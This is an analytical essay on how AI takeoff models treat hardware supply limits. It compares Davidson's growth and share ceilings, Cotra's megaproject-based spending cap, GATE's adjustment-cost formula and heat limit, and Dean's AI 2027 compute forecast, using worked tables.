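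A related objection is that automation may raise output by less than Davidson calculates. He assumes that people whose work AI takes over move at once to the remaining tasks. If many don't, output grows more slowly, and so does spending on chips, because the ceiling rises with output. He accepts that the assumption is unrealistic and that dropping it would lengthen takeoff. He expects the effect to be larger in the general economy than in AI research, where he thinks AI will take over parts of people's jobs without displacing them. This is a fair defence of his forecasts of software progress, but a weaker one for chip production, which depends on money and labour from the wider economy.

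The most direct supply-chain objection is that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could destroy TSMC's fabs, which make most of the world's most advanced chips. Critics have estimated that this would set AI development back by about 20 months, the time rivals would need to match TSMC's technology. That seems too short, because rivals would also need to build and ramp up enough fabs to replace TSMC's volume. New American fabs would reduce the loss, though more so in the 2030s than today. A growth ceiling can't represent such an event, because it limits how fast spending rises, and here production would collapse while buyers were offering more money than ever.

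Other inputs could also run short. Davidson says he didn't model the costs of energy, semiconductors or silicon except through the past trend in operations per dollar. That trend comes from decades in which chipmakers could usually get the power and materials they needed. Critics add that a rapid build-out of robots and other new machinery would create shortages of parts that nobody considers scarce now. The ceiling allows for such shortages only to the extent that similar ones slowed TSMC or 1940s munitions factories.

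*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer's written comments on a draft, doesn't discuss chip supply, but its point about delays applies there too. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, growth can accelerate without limit only if the delay between making an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero. The reviewer was thinking of software and of the time companies take to reorganize their work, and asked Davidson either to argue that these delays would vanish or to include them in the model. The argument is stronger for fabs, since nobody expects the time to build one to approach zero soon.

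According to its published summary, the framework ignores the time between developing AI and deploying it, along with other delays. Elsewhere, Davidson says he doesn't expect regulation or the effort of fitting AI into existing work to cause long delays in AI research or chip manufacturing. This doesn't address the physical lead time for constructing a fab and installing its tools.

Davidson makes some allowance for delays in his personal forecast. He adjusted the simulation results by eye, partly for the missing lags and partly for the chance of sudden leaps in AI ability. His median stayed at about three years, but he raised the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 20 and lowered the 10th from 0.8 years to 0.3. He doesn't say how much of the increase at the slow end is due to factory delays.

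The reviewer also asked for validation, such as starting the model in 2012 and comparing its output with the following decade. That would be a useful test of the growth ceiling in particular, although the ceiling would be more likely to pass because it was fitted partly to TSMC's growth from 2011 to 2021.

### Growth from the day of wake-up

The growth ceiling leaves out lead time, as the earlier example of physical expansion shows. Chipmakers produce 100 units of computing capacity a year, and the total stock, which loses 30% a year, is steady at 333 units. They order enough new fabs to double production, which take two and a half years to build and another year and a half to ramp up. Suppose they place the order at wake-up, on the first day of year 1. Under a growth ceiling of 22%, production starts to climb that same day.

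| Year | Ceiling: additions | New fabs: additions | Ceiling: stock at year's end | New fabs: stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 100 | 345 | 333 |
| 2 | 139 | 100 | 381 | 333 |
| 3 | 174 | 108 | 440 | 341 |
| 4 | 216 | 167 | 525 | 406 |
| 5 | 270 | 200 | 637 | 484 |

When the first new fab opens, production under the ceiling is already 73% above its starting level. By then the simulated industry has made 83 more units than its factories could have made, or ten months of its original output. After that, the comparison depends on how many fabs the chipmakers ordered. With a bigger order, their output could overtake production under the ceiling in year 5, but no order placed at wake-up could have changed output in years 1 and 2.

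This error makes the stock under the ceiling 29% too large at the end of year 3, but it has only a small effect on the length of takeoff. Developers have a 10,000-fold gap to close, and at the average speed in Davidson's hand calculation they would gain a factor of 1.29 in under three months. The error matters more for the number of AI systems the world can run, which is also 29% too large.

The example also assumes that production was not growing before wake-up. On Davidson's figures, it is already growing by about 20% a year, so fabs ordered earlier keep opening while the new ones are under construction. Two and a half years after wake-up, those earlier orders would have raised production by 65%, compared with 73% under the ceiling, so the ceiling would overstate output by only 5%.

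Fab construction time therefore poses little problem for Davidson's central case, because his growth rate after wake-up is close to the rate before it. But if a user of the playground raises the rate to 40% a year, the top of his range, production would be 2.7 times its starting level when the first new fab opened, and 65% more than the existing fabs and those already under construction could deliver.

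## A ceiling on the share of world output spent on compute

A growth ceiling limits how fast spending rises but not how high it goes. Spending of $100 billion a year that grew at Davidson's 22%, in a world economy of $100 trillion growing at 3%, would equal the whole of world output after about 36 years. A share ceiling limits the level instead:

I(t) ≤ s_max × Y(t),

where Y(t) is world output in year t and s_max is the largest fraction of it that can go to compute. If s_max is 10%, spending in that economy can reach $10 trillion a year. Nothing in the formula prevents it from getting there overnight. Modellers who use a share ceiling therefore usually pair it with a growth rate. Spending climbs at that rate until it reaches the maximum share and then grows only as fast as the economy.

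### Cotra's megaprojects

The idea of a spending ceiling came into takeoff modelling from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which asked when somebody could afford enough compute to train an AI that would transform the economy. To answer this, Cotra had to forecast spending on the most expensive training run up to 2100. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects the passages in which Cotra explains her choices.

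Cotra assumed a $1 billion run in 2025 and asked what an AI company could raise by 2040. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and had market values about ten times as high. She thought a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She expected compute for the final run to make up a tenth to a half of the project's total cost, so she settled on $100 billion for the run. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra's text rounds this to two years, while Hadshar and Davidson both say her model uses 2.5 years.

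Her ceiling was 1% of the largest country's GDP, after which spending would grow with that country's economy at 3% a year. She based the 1% on two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years, or roughly 0.3% a year, and the Apollo program cost about 3.6% spread over its four peak years, or roughly 0.9% a year. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a summary of her model, she set the ceiling above the typical megaproject's spending because AI would be worth more economically and strategically.

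The comparison is loose because the megaproject figures cover everything the projects bought, while Cotra's 1% covers only the compute for one training run. By her ratio of project cost to training-run cost, a run costing 1% of GDP would be part of a project costing 2% to 10%, and most of that range is above Apollo's total.

Cotra's forecast of spending growth has held up better than the alternatives offered at the time. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) expected the largest training run by 2024 to cost $35 million and the cost to double every 8.4 years. At that pace, the cost would take more than a century to reach 1% of American GDP. By 2023, a training run had cost more than $35 million. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) found that Cotra and Davidson were both close on spending growth and that their large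 error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when it was nearer 200%. The ceiling remains untested because no training run has come close to it.

### Davidson's 10%

The Full Takeoff Model caps spending on all the world's compute, not just one training run, at 10% of world output. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson starts from wages, which make up about 60% of GDP. If AI comes to do the work that human brains do now, the world might spend a similar share of its output on renting chips. He lowers the figure to 10% because running AI involves other costs and the price of mental work could fall if physical inputs become the scarce ones.

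Davidson's report gives the ceiling as 30% instead of 10% in two places, which looks like a remnant of an earlier draft. He thinks one training run could use about a tenth of the world's compute, so a 10% ceiling would allow a run costing 1% of world output, and a 30% ceiling would allow 3%. Cotra's limit works out to 0.25%. Davidson justifies his higher limit by arguing that AI would already be producing tens of trillions of dollars a year by then.

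In a fast build-out, the 10% ceiling is tighter than the comparison with wages justifies. Wages are a yearly payment for work, and the AI equivalent is the yearly rent on chips, but the ceiling applies to purchases of new chips. Suppose, as before, that owning a unit of compute costs 0.4 of its purchase price a year and 30% of the stock drops out annually. If the stock is steady, yearly purchases are 0.3 per unit, a little less than the rent. If the stock is growing by 50% a year, they are 0.8 per unit, twice the rent. Buyers would then reach the ceiling while AI's users were paying only 5% of world output for its services.

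More recent modellers have tended to limit hardware growth by means other than a fixed share of world output. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the Full Takeoff Model and GATE back to Cotra's report, and both adopted her method for estimating how much compute human-level AI needs. GATE slows investment through the rising cost of expansion. The fixed 10% ceiling remains mainly in the Full Takeoff Model, which people still run. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox put newer estimates from Epoch AI into it in 2025 and got human-level AI in 2030 instead of 2043. He corrected growth rates, so he presumably left the 10% ceiling unchanged.

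### How many years until the ceiling binds

If s_0 is the present share and g_s is the yearly growth rate of the share, spending reaches the ceiling after

T = ln(s_max / s_0) ÷ ln(1 + g_s) years.

The share of world output spent on compute grows only when spending grows faster than the economy. Its growth rate, g_s, is given by 1 + g_s = (1 + spending growth) ÷ (1 + output growth). With continuous rates like Davidson's, the share's growth rate is spending growth minus output growth, or 22% − 3% = 19%.

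Epoch AI's GATE simulations begin with spending of $200 billion a year, which is a reasonable starting point for estimating the present share. World output is very roughly $100 trillion, so the share is 0.2%. It is probably higher in late 2026, given how fast TSMC's sales have grown. At $1 trillion a year it would be 1%. When Davidson wrote, the AI chip market was about $20 billion and world output was $85 trillion, a share of about 0.02%. The table shows how many years spending would take to reach 10% of output if output grows 3% a year.

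| Starting share | Spending grows 22% a year | Spending grows 40% a year | Spending doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (Davidson's figures) | 32 | 16 | 9 |
| 0.2% (GATE's starting point) | 21 | 11 | 6 |
| 1% (spending of $1 trillion) | 12 | 6 | 3.5 |

The growth rate matters more than the exact ceiling. If compute spending started at 0.2% of world output and that share grew 22% a year, it would reach a 30% ceiling only six years later than a 10% one.

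Faster economic growth doesn't make spending reach the ceiling sooner in Davidson's model. His limit on how fast spending can grow rises with economic growth, so the share of world output spent on compute still climbs 19% a year in a boom. Over a three-year takeoff, the share rises by a factor of about 1.8, so it would reach 10% only if it was already about 5.7% at the start. This fits Davidson's remark that the simulations typically reach AI able to do all cognitive tasks before spending reaches the ceiling.

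Actual spending could reach the ceiling sooner, because Davidson's growth ceiling applies to the quantity of chips, while the argument from wages is about money. If scarcity doubled the price of chips, buyers would be paying 10% of world output when the model showed 5%, and the ceiling would bind 3.6 years earlier than in the table's first column of growth rates. Using both ceilings requires tracking prices separately, which the Full Takeoff Model doesn't do.

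### Savings, political will and competing uses

It isn't obvious what a maximum share measures. One possibility is that it measures the limits of saving and lending. Money for chips has to come out of consumption or other investment, and lenders will only put so much into one risky venture. Cotra had this in mind when she added up cash and borrowing. But this limit can change. If AI earned very high returns, investors would accept more risk and households might save more. Cotra also expected AI companies to become a larger part of the economy and so be able to borrow more.

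The megaproject comparison depends instead on political will. The American government chose how much to spend on the atomic bomb during a war and on the Moon landing during a contest with the Soviet Union, and it could have chosen differently. The researcher Lennart Heim told Fortune (2024) that to spend 1% of GDP on a single run, "the capabilities need to be quite good". That makes the limit depend on how capable AI has become, which is what takeoff models are meant to forecast. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued that AI's effect on the economy could raise the spending ceiling arbitrarily high.

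Davidson's reduction from 60% to 10% is partly about competing uses, since the economy also needs buildings, food and transport, which no amount of thinking can replace. Of the three readings, this one comes closest to a physical limit. But it concerns the resources of the whole economy, and chipmakers would run out of specialised ones, such as clean rooms and lithography machines, long before the world ran short of workers or materials in general. When Davidson wrote, 10% of world output was about 15 times the semiconductor industry's revenue of $550 billion.

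Some analysts use a share of output only to set a budget, then check what that budget could physically buy. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* assumes the American government has the political support and money to pool private compute and invest the same fraction of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at their peaks. It then examines physical bottlenecks, with a separate estimate of whether there would be enough power to run the chips. The resulting estimate is a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027.

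### Two economies with different factories

Neither the share ceiling nor the years-to-ceiling formula includes a lead time. In this example, two economies each spend 1% of output on compute and buy 100 units a year. Each has a steady stock of 333 units, 30% of which goes out of use each year. At the start of year 1, buyers in both economies decide to raise spending to the ceiling of 2%. Output and the normal price of a unit stay constant. New factories take one year to deliver in the first economy and four years in the second.

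| Year | Stock in a model with a 2% ceiling | Stock with a one-year lead time | Stock with a four-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 433 | 333 | 333 |
| 2 | 503 | 433 | 333 |
| 3 | 552 | 503 | 333 |
| 4 | 587 | 552 | 333 |
| 5 | 611 | 587 | 433 |

The model gives the same path for both economies. By the end of year 4, that path is 6% too high for the first and 76% too high for the second. The two economies might also look the same in spending data. If buyers in the second economy bid up the price of the existing 100 units until it doubled, they would spend 2% of output from the first year, as the model predicts, but get no extra hardware.

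The further the present share is below the ceiling, the larger the one-year jump in hardware that a ceiling alone would allow. Starting from 0.2%, a 10% ceiling with no limit on growth would let buyers install 50 times the usual annual additions in a single year. The 22% growth rate in the Full Takeoff Model prevents this, so any allowance the model makes for factory construction comes from that rate, not from the ceiling.

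### Projections over decades

The best argument for a share ceiling is that long projections give impossible results without one. Cotra's forecast covers 75 years. If spending on the largest run started at $1 billion in 2025 and doubled every 2.5 years, it would double 30 times by 2100 and reach a billion billion dollars. That is more than a thousand times what world output would be in 2100 if it grew 3% a year. With her ceiling, spending flattens out in the 2040s and reaches about $2 trillion by 2100.

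The same arithmetic helps judge whether a current trend can last. Fortune reports Heim's warning that the hardware for training one frontier model could in theory cost more than US GDP by around the mid-2030s. His point was that the trend had to break. "At some point you will hit the limits," he said. *Transformative AI and Compute* recounts that in 2018 Carey extrapolated the spending growth of the time and found that spending would reach 1% of US GDP within 3.5 to 10 years.

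The trend Carey studied slowed long before that. In 2022 the largest known training run cost about $10 million, roughly 1/20,000 of 1% of American GDP. A share ceiling sets the latest date by which a trend must end, but the trend may end much earlier for other reasons.

For a forecast as long as Cotra's, having a ceiling matters more than its exact percentage. If she had set it at 10% of GDP instead of 1%, spending that doubled every 2.5 years would have reached it about nine years later.

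## A cost that rises with the speed of expansion: the GATE model

An adjustment cost rises with the speed of expansion but, unlike a ceiling, doesn't limit how much buyers can spend. Economists have long included such costs in models of ordinary investment. *GATE* applies the idea to computing hardware and makes the cost much steeper.

### The planner

In GATE, a planner runs the world economy, so there are no chip buyers and no chip market. The planner divides each year's output among consumption, computing hardware, ordinary capital such as buildings and vehicles, chip research and software research. It also decides how much of the compute stock trains new AI systems and how much runs existing ones. It makes these choices to maximize the average household's satisfaction from consumption, added up over all future years. Satisfaction a year from now counts for about 5% less than satisfaction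 today. An extra dollar is worth less to a richer household, and with the default settings, doubling consumption cuts its value to 37% of what it was.

The planner can give any share of output to compute, as long as the five uses together don't exceed output, which starts at $110 trillion a year. To find the best plan, the program begins with a guess for every year and adjusts it in whatever direction raises the household's total, until further changes stop helping. It adjusts 800 numbers, five for each of 160 years, and reports the first 80 years.

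In GATE, the return on investment in compute comes from automating tasks. By default, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. That share stays fixed until effective training compute reaches about 4 × 10^30 operations, then rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase, reaching 100% at about 3 × 10^36. The largest training run at the start uses 5 × 10^25 operations. Using more compute to run AI on hard tasks can have the same effect as a training run up to 316 times larger. Even then, effective compute must grow more than 200-fold before AI can do any additional tasks, so the planner has to invest well before seeing a return.

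### The formula

Each year the planner pays

I_Q = Q/(χaH) × [(1 + a × I_q × H/Q)^χ − 1].

| Symbol | Meaning | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_Q | What the planner actually spends on hardware in a year | $200 billion at the start | $50–800 billion |
| I_q | What the same hardware would cost without friction | Follows from I_Q | |
| Q | Compute stock, in operations per year | See below | |
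| H | Operations per year that a dollar buys without friction | 10^18 at the start | 10^17 to 10^19 |
| χ | Exponent, which sets how steeply the cost rises | 4 | 3–5 |
| a | Timescale, in years | 2 | 1–4 |

A second equation is the stock identity in continuous time:

rate of change of Q = I_q × H − δQ,

where δ is the depreciation rate of 0.3 a year. The paper gives no range for it.

The first formula is easier to read after one substitution. I_q × H is the year's additions, so I_q × H/Q is additions as a share of the stock, which I_Q depends on through the brackets. Call this share x. Dividing what the planner pays by what the hardware would cost without friction gives

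I_Q/I_q = [(1 + ax)^χ − 1] ÷ (χax).

With the defaults, this multiple is [(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] ÷ 8x. If the planner adds as much capacity in a year as the whole existing stock, x is 1 and the hardware costs (81 − 1) ÷ 8 = 10 times its frictionless price. The last unit costs more than the average, at (1 + 2x)^3 times the frictionless price. For ordinary capital, GATE uses the same formula with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, so the multiple is only 1 + x/2.

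| Additions as a share of the stock | Compute: average cost multiple | Compute: multiple for the last unit | Ordinary capital: average cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 | 1.5 |
| 200% | 39 | 125 | 2 |

For ordinary capital, Epoch AI could draw on published estimates for these settings, including one from British data for 1970 to 2000 that put the timescale at one to three years. Nobody has made a comparable estimate of the exponent for compute. Epoch AI chose 4, compared with 2 for ordinary capital, because it reasoned that the chip supply chain is harder to expand.

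The result varies a great deal within the ranges that Epoch AI allows. This table shows the average cost multiple for doubling the stock in a year, before depreciation.

| | Timescale 1 year | Timescale 2 years | Timescale 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 3 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 10 |
| Exponent 4 | 3.8 | 10 | 39 |
| Exponent 5 | 6.2 | 24 | 156 |

The paper lists adjustment costs among its highly uncertain inputs. In its documentation, Epoch AI does not include them among the parameters it considers most important, which are the compute needed for full automation, the range over which automation happens, and the returns to research on chips and software. Epoch AI bases that judgment on its team's experience with the model, and it promises a sensitivity analysis that would show how much the results change with each input.

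### A slip in the paper's own example

The paper illustrates the timescale with an example in which the exponent is 2 and the timescale is one year. In that case, a planner who invests at a rate of 100% of the current stock per year loses around 70% of the investment to adjustment costs, a figure the documentation repeats.

The formula gives a different answer. With these settings, adding a share x of the stock costs x + x²/2 times the stock's value at frictionless prices. If the planner spends the full value of the stock, x + x²/2 = 1, so x = √3 − 1, or about 0.73. About 73% of the money therefore buys hardware, and 27% is lost to friction. If "investing 100%" instead means adding hardware equal to the whole stock, the cost is 1.5 times the stock's value, and a third of the spending is lost to friction. Most likely, someone reported the share that buys hardware as the share lost to friction.

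The error doesn't affect the simulations, and the mistaken statement happens to be roughly right for the settings GATE uses. With an exponent of 4 and a timescale of two years, spending an amount equal to the stock's value increases the stock by only 37%, and the other 63% of the spending is lost to friction.

### Buying speed

When spending is very high, the 1s in the formula stop mattering and additions grow as the fourth root of spending, so the planner has to spend 16 times as much to double them. At moderate levels of spending, additions respond a little more strongly. Spending ten times the value of the stock adds 100% to it, and spending twenty times its value adds 128%.

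This makes slower expansion cheaper. Suppose the planner wants to triple the hardware stock, with no depreciation and the same percentage growth every year. Without friction, the extra hardware would cost twice the value of the initial stock.

| Years taken | Total cost, as a multiple of the opening stock's value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2.8 |

Real chipmakers face something similar, since overtime and early tool deliveries cost more than a normal schedule. But the model's planner can always choose the first row of the table and get the hardware that year by paying the price, however high.

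### Testing the opening values

GATE's formula requires an initial compute stock, but the list of defaults has no entry by that name. The closest is the compute initially available for running AI systems, 10^28 operations a year. To get this figure, Epoch AI lowered two published estimates of the world's AI hardware, 10^29 and 3 × 10^29, by about a factor of ten because it doubted that AI developers could use all of that hardware.

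At the H100's price, a stock of 10^28 is worth only $10 billion, so the initial budget of $200 billion is twenty times the value of the installed hardware. The formula makes such rapid expansion very expensive for the planner.

| Opening stock (operations a year) | Value without friction | Additions bought with $200 billion | Cost multiple | Change in stock after depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
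| 10^28 | $10 billion | 1.3 × 10^28 | 16 | +98% |
| 10^29 | $100 billion | 5.2 × 10^28 | 3.9 | +22% |
| 3 × 10^29 | $300 billion | 8.8 × 10^28 | 2.3 | −1% |

In the first row, 94% of the money goes to friction, and a chip that sells for $30,000 costs the planner about $470,000. In the last row, the price is more reasonable, but $200 billion doesn't replace the hardware that goes out of use. Neither row resembles 2024, when AI companies bought chips at about the H100's market price and the stock grew quickly.

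Part of the problem is that GATE counts the premium for rapid expansion twice. The H100's price already reflects the scarcity and high profit margins of a rapid expansion, but the formula treats it as the price without friction and then multiplies it.

### From construction times to a price

Epoch AI took the two-year timescale from VerWey's building times, reasoning that the industry can expand capacity substantially in just under two years without extreme costs. The stock should then be able to grow by 50% a year, the reciprocal of the timescale, before adjustment costs become significant. That would fit an exponent of 2, with which growth of 50% a year would make hardware cost 1.5 times the frictionless price. With an exponent of 4, hardware would cost 3.8 times the frictionless price at that rate, so adjustment costs become significant well below it.

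As with Davidson's doubling times, the conversion turns a length of time into a rate and drops the delay. The equation for the hardware stock has no delay, so hardware the planner pays for starts running in the same period.

GATE's cost formula depends on the size of each year's additions relative to the existing stock. In the real industry, what takes time is building new fabs, which are needed only when yearly chip output has to rise. Under GATE's formula, an industry that only replaces the 30% of its stock that drops out each year, using fabs it already has, pays 2.3 times the frictionless price forever.

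The price in GATE doesn't depend on last year's additions either. Suppose two industries each have a stock of 100 units and are about to add 60. The first already has factories that can make 60 a year, while the second made 30 last year and would have to double its factory capacity. In GATE, both get their 60 units at 4.7 times the frictionless price. In reality, the first would pay the normal price and the second would have to wait for new fabs.

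Better chips cause a similar problem, because GATE measures additions in operations. Suppose a new design doubles the operations each chip can perform, while the same fabs make the same number of chips. If additions were 50% of the stock before, they are now 100%, and the formula treats this as a faster expansion. The year's hardware bill therefore rises 2.7-fold, and the price of each operation rises by a third when it should have halved.

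The premium that the planner pays over the frictionless price also disappears from the economy, since it reduces consumption or other investment and buys nothing. Some real costs of haste are losses of this kind, such as the extra labour and materials used in rushed construction. But when scarcity drives up the price of a chip, much of the increase becomes profit for the chipmaker, who can spend it on other things. GATE therefore probably overstates how wasteful rapid expansion is for society, while also allowing expansion to happen sooner than it could in reality.

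### Foresight and yearly steps

The default planner knows from the start that AI will eventually be able to do every task, and how much compute that will take. GATE therefore has no delay like the one in the Full Takeoff Model, where spending speeds up only after wake-up. With the default settings, according to the post that launched *GATE*, the planner immediately gives 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. That share is twice Davidson's ceiling, and the planner spends it long before AI earns anything comparable. Epoch AI calls the prediction unrealistic and attributes it to simplifications such as the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without extra equipment like robots.

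If all $20 trillion went on hardware and the opening stock were 10^28, the planner would add about five times the stock in the first year. That is only four times the additions under Epoch AI's opening budget, for a hundred times the spending, at 390 times the frictionless price. The adjustment cost therefore slows hardware growth considerably but does little to limit spending. One reason the planner accepts such prices is that a larger stock makes the next expansion cheaper. Adding 100 units to a stock of 100 costs ten times the frictionless price, but adding 100 to a stock of 200 costs 3.8 times.

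GATE has no lead time for building factories. If it had one of, say, two years, the planner would foresee it and order factories two years before they were needed, so the delay would hardly affect the results after the first few years. But foresight wouldn't help in the first two or three years, when the planner wants to spend a fifth of world output.

Users can switch on an option that makes the planner uncertain about how many tasks AI will eventually do. In an example from the documentation, investors start with a 50% belief that AI will never do more than half of all tasks, 30% that it will stop at 80%, and 20% that it will do everything. When AI passes the halfway mark, their belief in full automation rises to 45%, and when it passes 80%, they become certain. (The paper's formula would give 40% for the first step.) The option makes investment less aggressive at the start. Passing each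 threshold later gives the planner a reason to spend more, but real factories would take years to deliver the extra chips.

GATE runs in one-year steps. If the program updates its stock of chips at the end of each step, as such programs usually do, chips bought in one year start work in the next. This delay resembles a short lead time, but it comes from the step length rather than the theory, so monthly steps would cut it to a month.

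Long time steps also overstate the cost. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold a year. Matching this growth and replacing the 30% of the stock that drops out requires additions equal to 190% of the opening stock. In a single yearly step, the formula makes these additions cost 35 times the frictionless price. If the same growth happens continuously, the stock gets larger during the year, so each addition is smaller relative to it. The multiple is then 15, and total spending is less than half as high. According to the paper, steps of different lengths give similar answers as long as they are short enough, but a year is too long at this speed.

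Even a multiple of 15 is hard to reconcile with the chip market. If the opening stock is 10^29 operations a year, worth $100 billion without friction, 2.6-fold growth would cost about $3 trillion on the continuous calculation. If it is 10^28, the cost would be about $300 billion, which is believable but buys a tenth as much hardware. Anyone who checks only the dollar figures can therefore miss a steep adjustment cost when the opening stock is low.

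### The heat limit

GATE's other limit on hardware, the cap on usable compute from waste heat, applies however slowly the planner builds. Epoch AI assumes that the world could give computing at most 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates in a year. That is about 5 × 10^22 joules. Chips of the current type might eventually perform 4 or 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, which gives the limit of 2 × 10^38 operations a year. The formula is

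usable compute = Q ÷ (1 + Q/C_L),

where C_L is the limit. A stock a tenth as large as the limit is 91% usable, and a stock equal to the limit is half usable. However much hardware the planner adds, usable compute never quite reaches C_L.

The adjustment cost takes most of the hardware budget at the start, when the heat limit hardly matters. If the stock of 10^28 doubled every year, it would reach the limit in 34 years. By then the adjustment cost might be modest if expansion had slowed, but the heat limit would be unchanged.

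Epoch AI's range for the limit runs from about 9 × 10^34 to 5 × 10^41 operations a year. The top assumes the use of all the energy the Earth radiates. The bottom assumes less efficient chips and only as much energy as people consume today, but it is still 23 doublings above the opening stock. The default assumes ideal chips from the first day. At the efficiency of an H100, which draws about 700 watts, the default's heat allowance would support only about 7 × 10^34 operations a year, slightly below the bottom of the range.

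Although the heat limit concerns energy, it doesn't represent power supply. A developer who can't get a grid connection in 2027 faces a local electricity shortage, but the limit would not restrict growth until the world's chips gave off more heat than all of today's energy use.

### What the authors and their critics say

Epoch AI treats the adjustment cost as a partial stand-in for supply-chain limits. *GATE* justifies the formula by the difficulty of expanding chip production, but leaves to future work the constraints that the formula doesn't fully capture, such as energy and electricity. It adds that chip-manufacturing capacity and infrastructure could also hold back compute "in ways not fully captured by our super-linear investment costs". According to the paper, including these constraints could substantially change when and how widely people use AI.

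The GATE paper also acknowledges that the model produces no prices, wages or interest rates, because a planner makes every decision. This makes the formula hard to check, since comparing the premium with actual chip prices requires working it out from the equations, as in the tests above.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. With its default settings, the model produced 23% growth in world output in 2027, which both thought had about a one-in-a-thousand chance. Benzell then entered the largest compute requirement for full automation that the website allows and still got 10% growth around 2030. He was testing the compute requirement, not the adjustment costs, but the result suggests that the default adjustment costs don't slow growth in the model much.

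Fradkin wondered whether the model accounted for energy at all. Benzell suggested that energy might be part of GATE's "non-accumulable factor", which covers things like land that investment can't increase. That would leave energy out of the default simulations, which give this factor zero weight in production. Both thought such scarce resources should become more of a bottleneck as everything else grows, but the model's production formula doesn't allow this even when the weight is positive.

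Benzell also objected to GATE's planner, because real countries disagree about where production should be and people save differently depending on their age. Competing AI companies duplicate each other's training runs too, so he would divide GATE's training compute by five to account for five leading developers. He thought this might delay the results by only about a year, because compute grows so fast.

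Epoch AI's reviewers were more favourable. One, an economist, thought that GATE's separate treatment of chips and software would become a benchmark for economic work on AI, and recommended publication in a good economics journal. The reviewer called some of the paper's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for an explanation of the chosen formula, especially for capital, because many readers wouldn't know why economists use it. But the reviewer accepted that a model has to start with some formula so that people have something to argue about.

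The same reviewer defended the planner as a starting point. If markets worked well enough, self-interested companies and investors would follow the planner's plan, except in research, where others benefit from a company's discoveries without paying. To study policy, the reviewer wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies that push investment away from the plan. GATE has an optional setting of this kind that makes the planner undervalue research, with a default factor of eight. It has nothing similar for factories, although a chipmaker who fears empty fabs will also build less than the planner would.

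## Models that track factory capacity or delivery delays directly

In GATE, the planner can get any amount of hardware in the same year if it pays enough. In a capacity model, buyers can instead get only what the factories can make. In a delay model, hardware arrives after a lead time, which may be fixed or may grow with the size of the expansion.

A capacity model builds up the earlier minimum of wafer, memory and packaging supplies from quantities that analysts can count:

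processors = min(w × y, m ÷ h, k).

Here w is the number of advanced wafers that go to AI processors, y the number of working processors per wafer, m the supply of memory stacks, h the number of stacks each processor needs, and k the number of processors that packaging plants can finish. In the earlier example, the supplies for 10, 8 and 7 million processors could come from 400,000 wafers that yield 25 processors each, 64 million memory stacks at eight per processor, and packaging capacity for 7 million processors. Multiplying 7 million by the operations each processor performs in a year gives the computing capacity added that year, about 2 × 10^29 operations a year at the H100's speed.

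The result depends on chip design as much as on factory capacity. If the next processor needs 12 memory stacks, the same memory plants can support only 5.3 million processors and become the limit. If each new processor also performs twice as many operations, the added computing capacity still rises by about half.

### The compute forecast in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about three years. In a supplement, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how much hardware the world could make in that time. He counts in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's processing performance counts as two. He estimates that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million of them in 2023, about 60% of a total of 2 million, and that the total rose to 5 million in 2024.

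Dean then looks for the scarcest input. AI processors used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometer wafers in 2023, and some of those lines reportedly ran at only 70% of capacity. Dean reasons that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of the wafers by 2027. Doubling 3% four times actually gives 48%, but TSMC was also adding about 15% to its capacity each year, which would lower the share to 27%. Both figures are consistent with his conclusion that wafers are very unlikely to be the limit before 2028.

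Packaging and high-bandwidth memory were much tighter constraints. Suppliers had expanded both about 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024. TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6-fold a year through 2026, and SK Hynix expected demand for its memory to grow at the same rate. Dean thought both would beat these figures and double each year, but he divided that growth by 1.2 because newer products are harder to make. That gives growth of about 1.65-fold a year, close to what the companies had announced.

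Better chips add a further factor of 1.35 a year. Dean takes this rate from Epoch AI's historical trend and checks it against Nvidia's product plans. He expects the main chip of 2027 to perform six times as many operations as the H100 on 2.4 times as much silicon. That is 2.5 times as many operations per unit of silicon after three years, or about 1.35 times a year. Multiplying 1.65 by 1.35 gives about 2.2, which he rounds up to 2.25.

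| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon produced, in H100-sized chips | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Performance per unit of silicon (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Additions, in H100-equivalents | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Stock at year's end, in H100-equivalents | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| AI data-center spending | $110B | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1T |

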